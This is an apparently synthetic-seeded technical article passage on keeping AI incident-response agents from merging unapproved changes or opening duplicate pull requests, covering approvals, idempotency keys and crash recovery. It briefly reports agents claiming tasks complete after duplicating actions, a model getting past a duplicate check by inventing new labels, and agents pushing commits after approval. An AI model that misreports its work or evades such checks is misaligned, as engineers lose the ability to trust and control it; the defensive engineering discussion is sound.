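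An access token can only allow or forbid merging, whereas a prompt can set a condition, such as an engineer's approval of the particular fix. To enforce that condition, a team needs code outside the agent that checks it, such as branch protection or a separate job.

OpenAI restricts its incident bot through both a prompt and permissions. The prompt tells the agent to use read-only tools and never change infrastructure. The bot's GitHub connection is also read-only, with five tools for inspecting code and pull requests, and OpenAI advises giving it a token with read access to only the affected repository. Even if the agent ignored the prompt, it would have no tool for editing files there. It also cannot open a pull request, so a team that wants a written fix needs another way to get one.

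The agent can still propose a rollback, which stays pending until a responder decides in Slack. OpenAI's program enforces this wait by declaring the tool to the agent but deliberately omitting the function that would normally answer the call. If the agent calls the tool when it shouldn't, the worst outcome is an unnecessary question in Slack. The drawback is that someone has to carry out every approved rollback separately.

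### What an approval should name

*From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, by the software company Elastic, describes an approval as a record linking the evidence, the proposed action, the person who decided, the deadline and what happened afterwards. For a merge, the proposed action should be an exact commit, which is a saved version of the code with an identifier that changes whenever the content does. An approval for checkout-svc might name the commit that sets the limit to 512Mi, the engineer on call and a deadline of 3:40 a.m.

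The approval in Bhat's tutorial is looser than this. The agent's request to the engineer includes a summary but has no field for a pull request number or a commit. If the agent opened a second pull request, the same "approved" could apply equally to that one. The code sketched for the Slack version does not check who clicked the button, so anyone who can see the message could approve. It also sets no deadline.

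OpenAI's bot checks the action more strictly. The request specifies a service and a version, and the program validates both before asking anyone to approve it. A comment in the sample code marks where a team should verify the responder's permissions. But the request stays pending until someone answers or the alert clears, at which point the program deletes the session. In a six-hour outage, someone could still approve a proposal from the first ten minutes, even though the team may have since deployed another version or found a different cause.

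By default, Elastic's approval step can wait indefinitely, so the company's example limits the whole workflow to 30 minutes, including the time spent collecting evidence. Elastic recommends choosing the limit to suit the action. Moving traffic during an outage may need a decision within minutes, while an approval for maintenance can stay valid for hours. If time runs out without a response, the workflow should take no action, because a lack of response isn't approval.

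An approval message can easily omit the approver's name. Elastic's sample Slack message prints "Approved by" followed by the reviewer's free-text notes, where a reader would expect a name. A team that copied the message would have to look up the approver elsewhere.

### When the diff changes after approval

Suppose the on-call engineer approves the checkout-svc pull request at 3:10 a.m. At that point it contains commit A, which raises the memory limit to 512Mi. Two minutes later the agent pushes commit B, which also switches off the price recalculation. The tests pass at 3:15. Whether B can now reach the main code on the strength of an approval for A depends on the team's settings:

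| Control | Effect at 3:15 a.m. |
|---|---|
| No rule about later changes | The approval still counts, and anyone with write permission can merge B |
| Dismiss stale approvals | GitHub has withdrawn the approval, and someone must approve the new diff |
| Require approval of the latest push | The old approval stands, but someone other than whoever pushed B must also approve |
| Merge command that names commit A | The command fails, because the branch now ends in B |

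Auto-merge makes the first case worse. GitHub turns it off when someone without write permission pushes new changes, but it stays on when an agent with write permission pushes them. If the engineer had enabled auto-merge at 3:10, GitHub would have merged B at 3:15 without anyone reading it.

*Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), warns that an attacker could add dangerous code after approval, just before the merge. Ordinary bugs can get in the same way, and an agent told to get the tests passing may routinely push again after an approval.

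The second and third settings differ when the engineer edits the agent's work. If the engineer thinks 512Mi is too much, changes it to 384Mi on the agent's branch and approves the result, one person has both written and approved the final figure. Dismissing stale approvals does not prevent this, because the engineer is not the author of the pull request. Requiring approval of the latest push means someone else has to approve the edit, so at night the engineer may have to wake a colleague to approve one changed number.

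Dismissing stale approvals can delay a fix even when nobody has edited it. GitHub withdraws the approval whenever the diff changes, which can happen when a related pull request reaches the main code or someone updates the branch. Where checks are required, GitHub by default also requires the branch to be up to date before merging. In a busy repository, an engineer can approve a fix and then lose the approval because a colleague merged something else and the branch had to be updated. If the outage costs $1,000 a minute, another three-minute review adds $3,000. A merge queue removes the need to update the branch by hand, because GitHub tests each change against the latest code before merging it.

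Naming the commit in the merge command is the most precise of these controls, but it covers only merges made with that command, not those made with the merge button on the website. This control suits a program that merges on a person's behalf, as in Bhat's tutorial. The program can store the identifier of the commit the engineer saw and include it in the command. If anyone has pushed a change since then, the merge fails and the program has to ask the engineer again.

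## Why a resumed job can propose the same fix twice

Branch protection and commit checks act on one pull request at a time. They don't stop an agent from opening a second pull request for the same incident, which can easily happen when a job stops part-way and starts again. Suppose the machine running the checkout-svc agent crashes just after the agent opens its pull request. The restarted job reads the same log, finds the same memory limit and opens another pull request. Opening a pull request is not idempotent, so the engineer on call now has two proposals to review.

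### What idempotent means

An operation is idempotent if carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. Let *x* be the state of a system and *f* an operation that turns one state into another. Then *f* is idempotent if, for every state *x*,

*f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*).

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a memory limit to 512Mi is idempotent, but doubling the limit is not, because a limit of 128Mi becomes 256Mi the first time and 512Mi the second. Similarly, a customer on a shopping site can safely submit a form twice if it sets the basket quantity to 2, but pressing "add to basket" twice adds two items.

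The equation describes the state an operation leaves behind, not the reply it returns. Deleting a file twice may produce an error the second time, but the operation is still idempotent because the file is gone after both attempts.

In Bhat's tutorial, the stand-in code host's merge function sets a field to "merged", so a second call changes nothing. Its function for opening a pull request adds an entry to a list, so two calls leave two entries. GitHub is a little safer because it rejects a second open pull request between the same two branches. But a new run often creates a new branch, and then GitHub accepts the duplicate.

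### Retries, checkpoints and "exactly once"

Retrying means sending a request again after it seems to have failed. This is safe only if the operation is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, gave agents tasks on simulated services, such as charging customers or starting deployments, and injected faults into the connection. Li then added a layer that automatically resent failed requests, as many software libraries do. The share of faulty runs in which the agent finished the task without duplicating anything fell from 72% to 50%. The layer resent each request before the agent could check whether the first one had worked.

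Checkpointing saves a job's progress so that it can continue after a crash. AWS's *Idempotency*, which documents the company's long-running functions, explains that a resumed function skips the steps it has completed and reuses their saved results. But a step that stopped before completing may run again, and if it had already opened a pull request, the rerun will open another.

Some checkpoints don't even prevent a completed step from running again. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a test of a workflow framework that is documented as resuming without repeating completed work. One step finished and saved its checkpoint, the next step failed, and the framework ran the first step again when it resumed. The framework's counter still showed the correct total because it had restarted from its initial value, so only a separate record of outside effects revealed the duplicate.

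A sender that receives no confirmation must either resend the message, which may deliver it twice, or give up, which may lose it, so it cannot guarantee "exactly once" delivery. As tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* explains, real systems deliver messages at least once and make the processing idempotent. A message that arrives twice then takes effect only once.

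### How one incident leads to several proposals

An alerting service usually sends each alert as a webhook, a web request to an address the team has chosen, and sends it again if it gets no confirmation. PagerDuty, whose alerts Bhat's tutorial imitates, retries four times over 20 minutes, according to Svix's *PagerDuty Webhooks Review*. The first delivery may well have arrived. *Idempotency and the X-Event-ID Header*, from the research platform Prolific's webhook documentation, lists timeouts and errors in the receiving program among the causes of redelivery. Prolific keeps the same identifier on every delivery of an event, but this helps only if the receiving program stores and checks the identifier.

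A crash, a new deployment or a pause for human approval can restart the program that runs the agent. In LangChain's agent framework, a paused job resumes from the beginning of the step that contains the pause, so any code in that step before the pause runs again. If a step opens a pull request and then waits for approval, it opens a second one when the engineer answers.

Some teams also have an agent search the logs on a schedule. A fix that is waiting for review does not stop the error, so the next search finds the error again. If the search runs hourly and a fix waits eight hours overnight, the agent could open seven or eight more pull requests.

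One cause can also set off two alerts. When checkout-svc crashes, one alert may report the restarts and another the failed orders. The alerts have different identifiers and perhaps different service names, so a program that only looks for repeated identifiers starts two investigations.

An agent can also repeat its own work without any crash. Suppose it writes a script that opens a pull request and then posts the link in Slack. If the Slack call fails, the agent may correct the script and rerun all of it. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, looked for this pattern in recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, mail and other apps. They found 1,897 blocks of code that had failed after at least one call meant to change something. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and made those calls again.

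Trofimov and Novikov then replayed a random sample of 200 such failures. In 143 of them, the first calls had taken effect and the researchers could judge the outcome. The agent's recovery did harm in 30 of those 143, and 20 of the 30 involved a duplicate. Only nine of the 200 episodes used models from 2026, so current agents may do better.

### When the reply is lost

The hardest duplicate to avoid comes from a request that worked but looked like a failure. In a lecture at UT Austin, Emmett Witchel gives the example of a program that asks GitHub to open a pull request titled "Handle empty cells":

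1. GitHub receives the request and creates pull request 88.
2. GitHub sends a reply containing the number 88.
3. The connection fails, and the reply never arrives.
4. The program reports a network timeout and exits with an error.

The program would report the same timeout if its request had never reached GitHub. If it tries again, it may create a second pull request. If it gives up, it has no record of pull request 88, which already exists, and can't send anyone the link.

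Witchel calls the time between the creation of the pull request and the program's record of it the "window of vulnerability". Keeping a record on disk doesn't close this window, because the program has to write the record either before or after it creates the pull request, and it can crash in between:

| Order | What a crash in between leaves | What a restarted program does if it trusts its records |
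|---|---|---|
| Record, then create | A record of a pull request that may not exist | Skips the creation, so the proposal is missing |
| Create, then record | A pull request without a record | Creates a duplicate |

A transaction in the team's database can make several changes take effect together or not at all, but it can't include creating a pull request on GitHub. If the program records "about to create" before creating the pull request and "created" afterward, an interruption can still leave only the first record. The restarted program then has to check GitHub to find out whether the pull request exists.

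If a team has to choose between the two orders, creating the proposal first is usually better for incidents because a missing proposal can prolong an outage, while a duplicate wastes some of a reviewer's time.

Checking whether a request went through before retrying it works well when only the reply was lost. In Li's experiment, the strongest models usually checked first and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of these cases. But when the original request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of cases. Typically they checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then the original went through as well. When the network delivered one request twice without reporting an error, the figure was 74%, because the agents had no reason to check.

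Li also proves that checking alone can't always prevent duplicates. The original request might never take effect, or it might take effect after a long delay, and until that delay ends, an agent sees exactly the same thing in both cases. To finish the task in the first case, it must eventually send the request again. If it does the same in the second case before the delay ends, it creates a duplicate. Waiting longer helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

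Li's simulated services did not include a code host, so the percentages may differ for pull requests. Still, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something, which is worrying because an engineer reading such a report would have no reason to look for a second pull request.

### Why the second patch may look different

When ordinary software retries a request, it runs the same code with the same values, so the second request is usually identical to the first. The receiving system can recognise the repeat by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from each request's contents. As tianpan.co points out, an agent instead writes the request again from scratch, often with the error message from the first attempt in its context. For checkout-svc, it might reword the title, reorder the description or set the limit to 384Mi instead of 512Mi.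 Any of these changes produces a different hash, so the receiving system treats the repeat as a new request.

Trofimov and Novikov tested how well comparing contents would have caught duplicates in their recorded runs. When the order of the fields was ignored, 96 of the 113 duplicated calls (85%) matched an earlier one. Most of the others came from a task in which an agent saved the same address several times under new names. So the method works fairly well for short calls, such as adding a product to a basket. It would probably do much worse for pull requests, because an agent can write the title, description and patch in many equivalent ways.

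Comparing contents can also block a change that the team needs. In the same runs, it would have matched 250 calls that the tasks required, such as adding a product again after emptying the basket. If someone lowers the checkout-svc limit next month and the crashes return, the correct fix may have the same diff as this one.

Asking the model to label each operation did not solve the problem in a small trial by Trofimov and Novikov, which used one fairly small model and 17 episodes. The model often gave a repeated operation a new label. Three times, the system rejected a repeat because its details had changed, and each time the model got past the check by generating another label.

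The stronger models in Li's experiment usually reused their labels, but they still had their first attempt in context. An agent in a new session doesn't have that context, so the label has to come from outside the model, for example from the alert.

### Two deliveries of the checkout-svc alert

Bhat's program starts a new session for every alert without checking whether it has already handled that alert. If PagerDuty receives no confirmation in time and sends the checkout-svc alert again, a second agent starts work on it.

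The second agent gets its own copies of the same three files. None of them lists open pull requests, so the agent cannot discover the first proposal. It will probably reach the same diagnosis, open another pull request and ask the engineer for approval again.

A crash can also cause a duplicate within a single session. When the agent requests a pull request, Bhat's program follows the "create, then record" order. It creates the pull request, then sends the result back to the session, whose event log is the record. If the program crashes between these steps and later reconnects to the session, the agent's request is still unanswered, so the program opens another pull request. The program keeps its list of seen events only in memory, so the crash erases it.

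### What a duplicate costs

Two proposals for one incident take longer to review than one, particularly if they differ. An engineer who sees memory limits of 384Mi and 512Mi has to work out whether the difference matters. The discussion is also split across two pull requests. One engineer might ask on the first whether the service has a memory leak, while a colleague approves the second without seeing the question.

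Reviewers often spend time on fixes that are later rejected. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) reports a median of three comments on fixes that developers closed because they were no longer relevant, including those replaced by another pull request, compared with two on merged fixes.

A duplicate may also be hard to spot in a busy project. According to *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026), 79.4% of the agent-written pull requests in a large collection were open at the same time as another one in the same project. Most were presumably separate pieces of work, but a reviewer would have to read them to be sure.

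If someone merges both proposals, the result depends on what each one changes. Two identical edits to the memory limit do no harm, because the second has no effect. If one sets 384Mi and the other 512Mi, Git reports a conflict that someone has to resolve. Fixes in different places are more dangerous because they can merge without a conflict. Suppose one agent makes a failed price lookup try three times, and another makes the function that calls it try three times. Each change is reasonable alone, but together they can send nine requests to a service that is already struggling.

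### How many rejected pull requests are duplicates

Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sampled 600 rejected pull requests written by five coding agents, including Codex, Copilot and Claude Code. Of the 562 they could still open, they labelled 142 as duplicates, about a quarter. (The paper's figure of 23% is a share of all 600.) Only a lack of any real human review was more common, with 228 cases.

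The pull requests come from AIDev, a public collection covering January to early August 2025, so the agents are much older than current ones. The "duplicate" label also includes work that somebody later combined into a larger pull request, and a person may have made the competing change. A team therefore can't use the figure to estimate how often a resumed job repeats itself.

Other researchers sampled the same collection and got quite different results. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, looked only at fixes, the category closest to incident response. In 72 of 326 cases (22%), another pull request had already resolved the issue. This was the most common reason for rejection. Abujadallah and colleagues also studied fixes but left out Codex, and they classed only 18 of 306 (6%) as replaced by another pull request. They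 found no clear reason for rejection in about half their sample, and some of those may also be duplicates.

People's pull requests are also rejected in favor of other work. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) found that an alternative solution was the reason for 9.2% of rejections for agents and 15.6% for people, though most rejections in both groups came with no explanation.

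In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) classify duplicates as a workflow problem rather than an agent failure. That makes sense for a resumed job, where the second patch may be just as correct as the first. A more capable model could still propose the same fix twice if the program that starts it doesn't check for an earlier proposal.

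## How to get one pull request per incident

An agent in a new session has no record of what an earlier session proposed, so the program that runs the agent has to check. UT Austin's lecture *Transactions prevent; convergence repairs* gives the core of a solution, which is to search the code host for the proposal, verify it if it exists, and create it only if it doesn't. A program can repeat these steps after a crash and still end up with one pull request. Incidents need a few extra steps, because one alert can start several runs and two runs rarely produce the same patch.

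### The method

The program needs an idempotency key, a stable identifier that lets it detect when it is repeating an action, in this case proposing a fix for the same incident.

1. Derive the key from the alert. For checkout-svc it could be *checkout-svc/crash-loop/1*, where the 1 stands for the first incident of this kind.
2. Claim the incident by adding a row with that key to a database that accepts each key only once. If the database rejects the row, another run has the incident, so stop unless that run's claim has expired.
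3. Have the agent write the fix, then save the finished commit together with its title, description and target branch.
4. Search the code host for a pull request with the key, including closed and merged ones.
5. If an open one exists, check that its latest commit is the saved one and that it targets the right branch. If both match, adopt it, meaning treat it as this run's own. If either differs, stop and ask a person.
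6. If none exists, push the commit and open a draft pull request that contains the key.
7. Record the pull request's number in the row.

The agent works only in step 3, and ordinary code handles the other steps, much as in GitHub Agentic Workflows. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires the agent's requests to reach that code as a saved file, so each request is complete before the code opens a pull request.

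UT Austin's version of the key contains both the task and the commit, as in "task:issue-412@92f3a10". This works for an ordinary program, which proposes the same commit on every attempt. But an agent that starts again writes a new patch with a new commit identifier, so a search for the new key would miss the old proposal. For agents, it is safer to leave the commit out of the key and use it only for the check in step 5. The program should also save the commit itself, not just the diff. A commit's identifier depends partly on its timestamp, so committing the same diff later would produce a different identifier and fail the check.

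The table shows what happens if the program crashes just after each step.

| Crash after | What remains | What the restarted run does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deriving the key | Nothing | Derives the same key and continues |
| 2. Claiming the incident | A row without a patch | Takes over the claim once it expires and runs the agent again |
| 3. Saving the commit | A row with a commit | Takes over the claim, skips the agent and searches |
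| 4. Searching | The same row | Searches again |
| 5. Adopting a pull request | The pull request and a row without its number | Finds and adopts it again |
| 6. Opening a pull request | The pull request and a row without its number | Finds it by the key, checks it and adopts it |
| 7. Recording the number | The pull request and a complete row | Confirms on the code host that the pull request exists |

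Every row ends with one pull request. A crash during step 3 wastes the most time, because the agent has to start over. In *Building the Always-On Watcher*, the agent's two phases took 279 seconds in the published run, so a crash near the end would waste nearly five minutes of an outage.

The restarted run also has to wait for the old claim to expire, so a half-hour claim can leave the incident without a proposal for half an hour after a crash. With a two-minute claim, a second agent starts while the first is still working. The program can avoid both problems by renewing its claim every 30 seconds and letting it expire after two minutes without a renewal.

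Step 6 leaves one gap. If the program crashes while its request to GitHub is still on the way, the restarted run may search before that request takes effect, find nothing and send a second one. The agents in Li's experiment often checked too early in the same way. If both runs use the same branch name, GitHub will reject the second request.

The pull request number recorded in step 7 saves time on the next run, but the record can go out of date. UT Austin treats the code host as more authoritative than such a record. If the row lists pull request 88 as open but an engineer has since closed it, the program has to use the status on GitHub.

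### Choosing the key

A good key stays the same through every repeat of one incident and changes for the next incident. The usual candidates each fail in some situation:

| Key | The same alert arrives twice | The alert fires again for the same fault | A different fault hits the same service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event ID | One proposal, if the sender reuses the ID | Duplicate | Separate proposal |
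| Alert fingerprint | One proposal | One proposal | No proposal, if it sets off the same alert |
| Error-group ID | One proposal | One proposal | Separate proposal, if the error differs |
| Service name | One proposal | One proposal | No proposal |
| Position in the workflow | Duplicate, if each delivery starts a new run | Duplicate | Separate proposal |

The event ID is too narrow a key to prevent duplicate pull requests. In *Sentry Errors Should Spawn Agents on Your Own Machine*, Phoenix describes a program that has an agent open a draft pull request for each new production error. Phoenix points out that one bug can cause ten thousand failures a day, and a program that used the event ID would start an agent for each one. Phoenix instead uses the issue ID from Sentry, an error-tracking service that groups events from the same error into an "issue".

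An error-group ID is usually close to the cause because it comes from the error, not from the error's effect on customers. However, it exists only if the failing program reports an error. In the checkout-svc incident, the operating system kills the process, which may prevent it from reporting anything, but the alert about restarts still fires.

OpenAI's incident bot groups alerts by fingerprint, an identifier that stays the same each time the same alert fires. In the example, the fingerprint is *checkout-api-high-error-rate*, and the bot opens one agent session and one Slack thread for it. This fingerprint describes a symptom, so different faults can share it. If a faulty release raises the error rate and a full database keeps it high an hour later, the bot treats the second fault as a repeat of the first.

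Using a service name as the key makes this problem much worse. *Building the Always-On Watcher* narrows the key a little by adding the error type, but in the published run the key was *ecommerce-api|Error*, even though the log contained the more specific "StockMismatchError". Almost any fault in that service could produce the same key. While the first pull request is open, a second, unrelated bug with that key would get a comment on that pull request instead of a fix. The guide describes this key as too broad and suggests refining it after the investigation.

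tianpan.co recommends a key made of the run's identifier, the step number and the name of the tool. It stays the same however the agent rewords its request, so it works well for retries within a run. A second run normally has a different identifier, though, and would get past the check. The two approaches combine easily. A team can use the alert fingerprint to identify the run and the position to identify each action inside it.

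The fingerprint and the error-group ID stay the same when an old fault returns, so the example key ends in a number that the program must increase when a new incident begins. Deciding when a new incident has begun takes some care.

### Where to keep the key

A hidden marker in the pull request's description is the simplest place to record the incident. The marker is an HTML comment, so it doesn't appear on the page, but programs can search for it, and it survives if the team loses its own database. GitHub's Agentic Workflows add one to everything they create, but it names only the workflow, so a team would have to add a second marker to tell incidents apart. Anyone who edits the description can delete the marker by accident. *Building the Always-On Watcher* instead uses a label, which reviewers can see and click to find related pull requests.

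A program should adopt an existing pull request only if the pull request contains the key. UT Austin warns against searching by title, because a title like "Handle empty cells" could also match a colleague's draft or an abandoned attempt.

A branch name can also contain the key, for example *incident/checkout-svc-crash-loop-1*. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull requests* describes how to list the pull requests from a given branch, which is more exact than searching descriptions. By default the list contains only open pull requests, so a program that doesn't request all states will miss closed proposals.

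A fixed branch name also helps because GitHub refuses to open a second pull request between the same two branches. GitHub's documentation does not guarantee this. The reference for creating a pull request has no idempotency key field and lists only three responses: created, forbidden, and a general code 422 for a request that failed validation or looked like spam. GitHub's *Creating a pull request* explains that commits can be added to the branch after the pull request is opened, but has no rule about a second request. In a post on the Japanese developer site Qiita, kyanny (2014) tried sending a second request and got code 422 with the message that a pull request already existed. From this, kyanny concluded that a program could safely repeat the request, but warned that GitHub might change undocumented behaviour without notice.

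GitHub still behaves this way, so the rule is a useful safeguard. But a program shouldn't read every 422 as "already exists", because a missing title can cause the same error. It's better to search again and adopt any pull request that turns up.

Agentic Workflows lack this safeguard by default. GitHub adds random characters to each branch name, so two runs create two branches and can open two pull requests. If a team turns this suffix off and the branch already exists, the job by default opens an issue instead of a second pull request. But the agent still chooses the rest of the name, so one session might pick *fix-oom* and another *raise-memory-limit*. The team has to give the agent the exact name in its prompt, which does not reliably enforce it. Another option, *recreate-ref*, deletes the existing branch and replaces it with the agent's version. GitHub intends it for branches whose last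 pull request has already been merged. On a branch under review, it would discard any commits an engineer had added.

Older tools offer the same choice. According to create-pull-request's *Releases*, version 1.4.0 of this GitHub Actions add-on introduced both a random suffix, to prevent clashes, and a setting that keeps updating one pull request until someone merges or closes it. Updating one pull request is the better starting point for incident fixes.

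A database row is the only one of these places that can stop a duplicate before the agent does any work. Phoenix's program inserts a row for the Sentry issue and starts the agent only if the row is new. But if the program crashes after inserting the row and before starting the agent, the row stays, every later delivery for that issue looks like a duplicate, and no agent investigates the error. Giving the row an expiry time would fix this, because a delivery after that time could start the agent.

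OpenAI's bot, by contrast, can open a second session for the same incident if an alert repeats after a restart, because it keeps active sessions and pending approvals in memory. OpenAI advises teams to save the fingerprints, session IDs and approved decisions permanently. The bot also gives each approval request a call ID, which it uses to ignore repeated deliveries of that request. But if the agent asks for the same rollback twice, the second request has a new call ID, and the only safeguard is an instruction in the prompt to ask once.

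All three places are worth using because they fail at different points. The row determines which run starts an agent, the branch name lets GitHub reject a duplicate that gets past the row, and the marker helps people and programs find the proposal later.

### Two workers on one incident

Suppose two copies of a program receive the checkout-svc alert at 3:05 a.m. Both search GitHub before either has opened a pull request, so both find nothing and each opens one. The uniqueness rule in the database can prevent this because both copies try to insert the same row and only one succeeds. tianpan.co advises against having the program read the table before writing to it, since both copies could read before either writes.

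Agentic Workflows can get a similar effect without a database. GitHub's *Concurrency Control* explains that scheduled runs of the same workflow never overlap. GitHub's *Triggers* describes a setting, *skip-if-match*, that searches GitHub before the agent starts and skips the run if it finds a matching open item. With both in place, an hourly search of the logs would open one pull request overnight instead of eight. The *skip-if-match* search has to be specific, because if it matches any open incident fix, an unreviewed fix for the search page would stop the agent from proposing one for checkout.

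Runs started by different issues can overlap, even if the issues concern the same outage. By default, GitHub runs only one agent job at a time for each AI engine, across all workflows. This reduces the overlap, but an urgent fix may have to wait while an agent updates the documentation.

A harder case is a worker that only seems to have crashed. *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (van Dongen, 2026) describes "zombie" processes that resume writing after a replacement has started. The standard defence is fencing, in which each takeover gets a higher attempt number and the storage system rejects writes that carry a lower one.

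Suppose worker A claims the incident as attempt 1 and then freezes. Its claim expires, worker B takes over as attempt 2, and A wakes up. What happens next depends on how far A got:

- If A had not saved its commit, the database now rejects the save because the attempt number is too old, and A stops.
- If A had already saved its commit, B is using that same commit. Both push it to the same branch, which changes nothing the second time, and GitHub rejects the second pull request.

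This is the main reason to save the commit before opening a pull request. GitHub can't check attempt numbers because a request to create a pull request has no field for one, so fencing alone would not stop A at the last step. When the requests use the same commit and branch, it doesn't matter which arrives first.

### When to update, open a new one or ask

The method works as long as the search finds either nothing or exactly the saved proposal, but in a long incident it will often find something else.

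| Situation | What the program should do |
|---|---|
| The alert fires again while the proposal is open | Update the evidence in the description |
| The main code has moved, without a conflict | Leave the pull request alone |
| A later run has a different patch, and nobody has started reviewing the old one | Replace the commit on the same branch |
| The fault returns after the fix is in production | Open a new pull request that links to the old one |
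| A person has closed the proposal or added commits to it | Ask the engineer on call |
| A later run has a different patch, and a review has begun | Post the patch as a comment and ask |
| The main code has moved and now conflicts with the fix | Ask |
| A proposal for another alert changes the same file | Post the patch as a comment there and ask |

GitLab's *Incident Automation (inc-automate)* is a good model for updating the evidence. The service has Claude add background information to each follow-up task that GitLab's engineers get after an incident. It writes this information between two hidden markers in the task's description. If it runs again, for example because someone reopened the task, it replaces only the text between the markers, so repeated runs leave a single block and anything an engineer wrote outside it survives. The same approach would work for a pull request. The service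 also posts a comment that mentions the responsible team's manager, and this step needs its own check because the markers don't prevent a second comment.

### A person closed the proposal

Renovate, a tool that proposes updates to a project's external libraries, avoids duplicate pull requests without using agents. Renovate's *Pull Requests* explains that the tool keeps no database and finds its earlier pull requests by branch name and title. If someone closed "Update lodash to v4.17.21", Renovate treats that as a refusal and doesn't propose that version again. When version 4.17.22 comes out, the title changes, so Renovate opens a new pull request.

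This fails when the key is too broad. Some teams have Renovate combine many updates under the title "All non-major updates". If Renovate treated closing that pull request as a refusal, it would never propose a minor update again, so it recreates the pull request whenever someone closes it and marks it "immortal" to warn the reader. With a broad incident key, a tool must likewise either ignore an engineer's refusal or apply it to faults the engineer has never seen.

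Rejecting an incident fix doesn't resolve the incident. If an engineer closes the checkout-svc proposal because they suspect a memory leak, the checkout page is still broken. The program should point the next responder to the closed pull request and wait for instructions. *Building the Always-On Watcher* instead checks only open pull requests and measures the error rate every 60 seconds, so an engineer who closed a proposal at 3:10 could find a new draft at 3:11.

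Software can close a pull request too, so a closed one isn't always a refusal. Agentic Workflows have an expiry setting, which GitHub's own code-cleaning workflow uses to close unmerged proposals after two days. The program needs to check who closed the pull request. The expiry setting also can't clear away outdated fixes during an outage, because GitHub rounds any period shorter than 24 hours up to a full day.

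### The alert returns after the merge

Suppose the engineer merges the higher memory limit at 3:20 and the last new container starts at 3:28. An alert at 3:24 still comes from the old containers, so it belongs to the same incident. An alert at 3:45 means the fix did not work or something else is wrong. The program should therefore increase the number in the key only for alerts that arrive after the deployment finishes, so it has to track deployments as well as merges.

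Phoenix's program starts one agent per Sentry issue "and never again for that issue", so if the first fix fails, the error gets no second proposal. OpenAI's bot deletes its session when the alert clears, and the next alert with the same fingerprint starts a new one. The new agent can search a file of past incidents, but the sample code always writes the same sentence under "resolution", saying that the incident was resolved and the app did not execute a rollback. The new agent can therefore read the earlier one's diagnosis, but can't learn from the file what ended the outage.

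That history matters because a returning fault is evidence that the first diagnosis was wrong. If checkout-svc has a memory leak, an agent that doesn't know about the earlier fix may raise the limit again, from 512Mi to 1Gi. The fault may also return under a different key. With the new limit, a leaking service might crash every 15 minutes instead of every minute or two. That could be too rare to set off the crash-loop alert, so the next alert would be about failed orders. A program can allow for this by giving every new run the recently merged fixes for the same service, whatever alert they came from.

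### The code or the patch has changed

When the main branch changes but the lines edited by the fix do not, the pull request's commit stays the same, so the check in step 5 still passes. Updating the pull request's branch anyway could cancel an existing approval. If the program does update that branch, it has to save the new commit identifier first, or its next run will treat the update as someone else's work.

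If an agent's incident fix conflicts with the main branch, a person should look at it before the agent rebuilds the patch. The conflict means that someone has just changed the same lines, perhaps to fix the same outage by hand, and a rebuilt patch might undo that fix. Renovate can safely rebuild its library updates automatically because the right result is always the new version number. According to Renovate's *Updating and rebasing branches*, it rebuilds a conflicting branch from the latest main code until a person pushes a commit to it, but it will overwrite changes that an engineer makes by amending Renovate's own commit.

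The second run may also have written a better patch, for example because ten more minutes of memory readings revealed a leak that the first run missed. Renovate can compare version numbers to find the newer of two updates, but no similar check shows which of two patches is better. If nobody has looked at the first patch, the program can replace it and mention the earlier version in the description. Once a review has begun, the program should post the new patch in a comment, because replacing the first one would change the diff while someone is reading it. The disagreement is useful to the reviewer because it shows that the diagnosis is less certain than either description suggests.

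Agentic Workflows can push to an existing pull request. By default, if GitHub rejects the push because someone else has added commits, the job opens another pull request that targets the first one's branch. A team that wants a single proposal can turn this off.

### One cause, two alerts

A key derived from the alert about checkout-svc's restarts won't match one derived from the alert about failed orders. If the paging service can group the two alerts into one incident, the program can use the incident's number in the key.

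Otherwise, before opening a pull request, the program can check whether another open incident fix changes the same file. Both checkout-svc agents would probably edit the same configuration file, so this check would catch the duplicate even if one chose 384Mi and the other 512Mi. It would miss the duplicate if one agent raised the memory limit and the other added retries to the payment code.

tianpan.co suggests a more flexible check, in which a model turns each proposed action into a list of numbers and the program compares them. Above a similarity of about 0.85 to 0.9, the program asks for confirmation before acting. The article would rather block a real action by mistake than let a duplicate through. That is sensible for charging a credit card, but during an outage a missing fix usually costs more than a second one to read. Posting the second patch as a comment on the first pull request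 avoids the choice. The engineer has both patches in one place and can ask for a separate pull request if the faults turn out to be unrelated.

### What durable execution leaves to the author

Durable-execution systems save the result of each step as a job runs and resume from the last saved result after a crash, so they take over much of the work described here. Van Dongen, who writes for Restate, a maker of such a system, argues that the checkpoints in most agent frameworks leave about 80% of the hard work to the developer. That figure is a sales argument, but the list of missing pieces is sound. The system has to detect and restart dead jobs, and keep retry limits across restarts. A job that waits days for approval should also resume on the version of the code it started with, because a new release that builds the key differently could make it search for the wrong key.

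AWS lets a program name each run of a durable function and treats the name as an idempotency key. If a second request has the same name and input, AWS returns the existing run instead of starting another. If the input differs, it returns an error. This would handle repeated alerts well, provided the input contains only details that stay the same. If the input included the delivery time, for example, every repeat would return an error.

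The rule also applies to finished runs, including those that failed or timed out. If the first checkout-svc run times out, a repeat of the alert returns the old failure and no agent starts. To allow a retry, the program can add an attempt number to the name of the run while keeping the key in the pull request the same. If the fault returns a month later with the same input, AWS returns the old result, unless it has already deleted the record. Including the incident number in the key prevents this.

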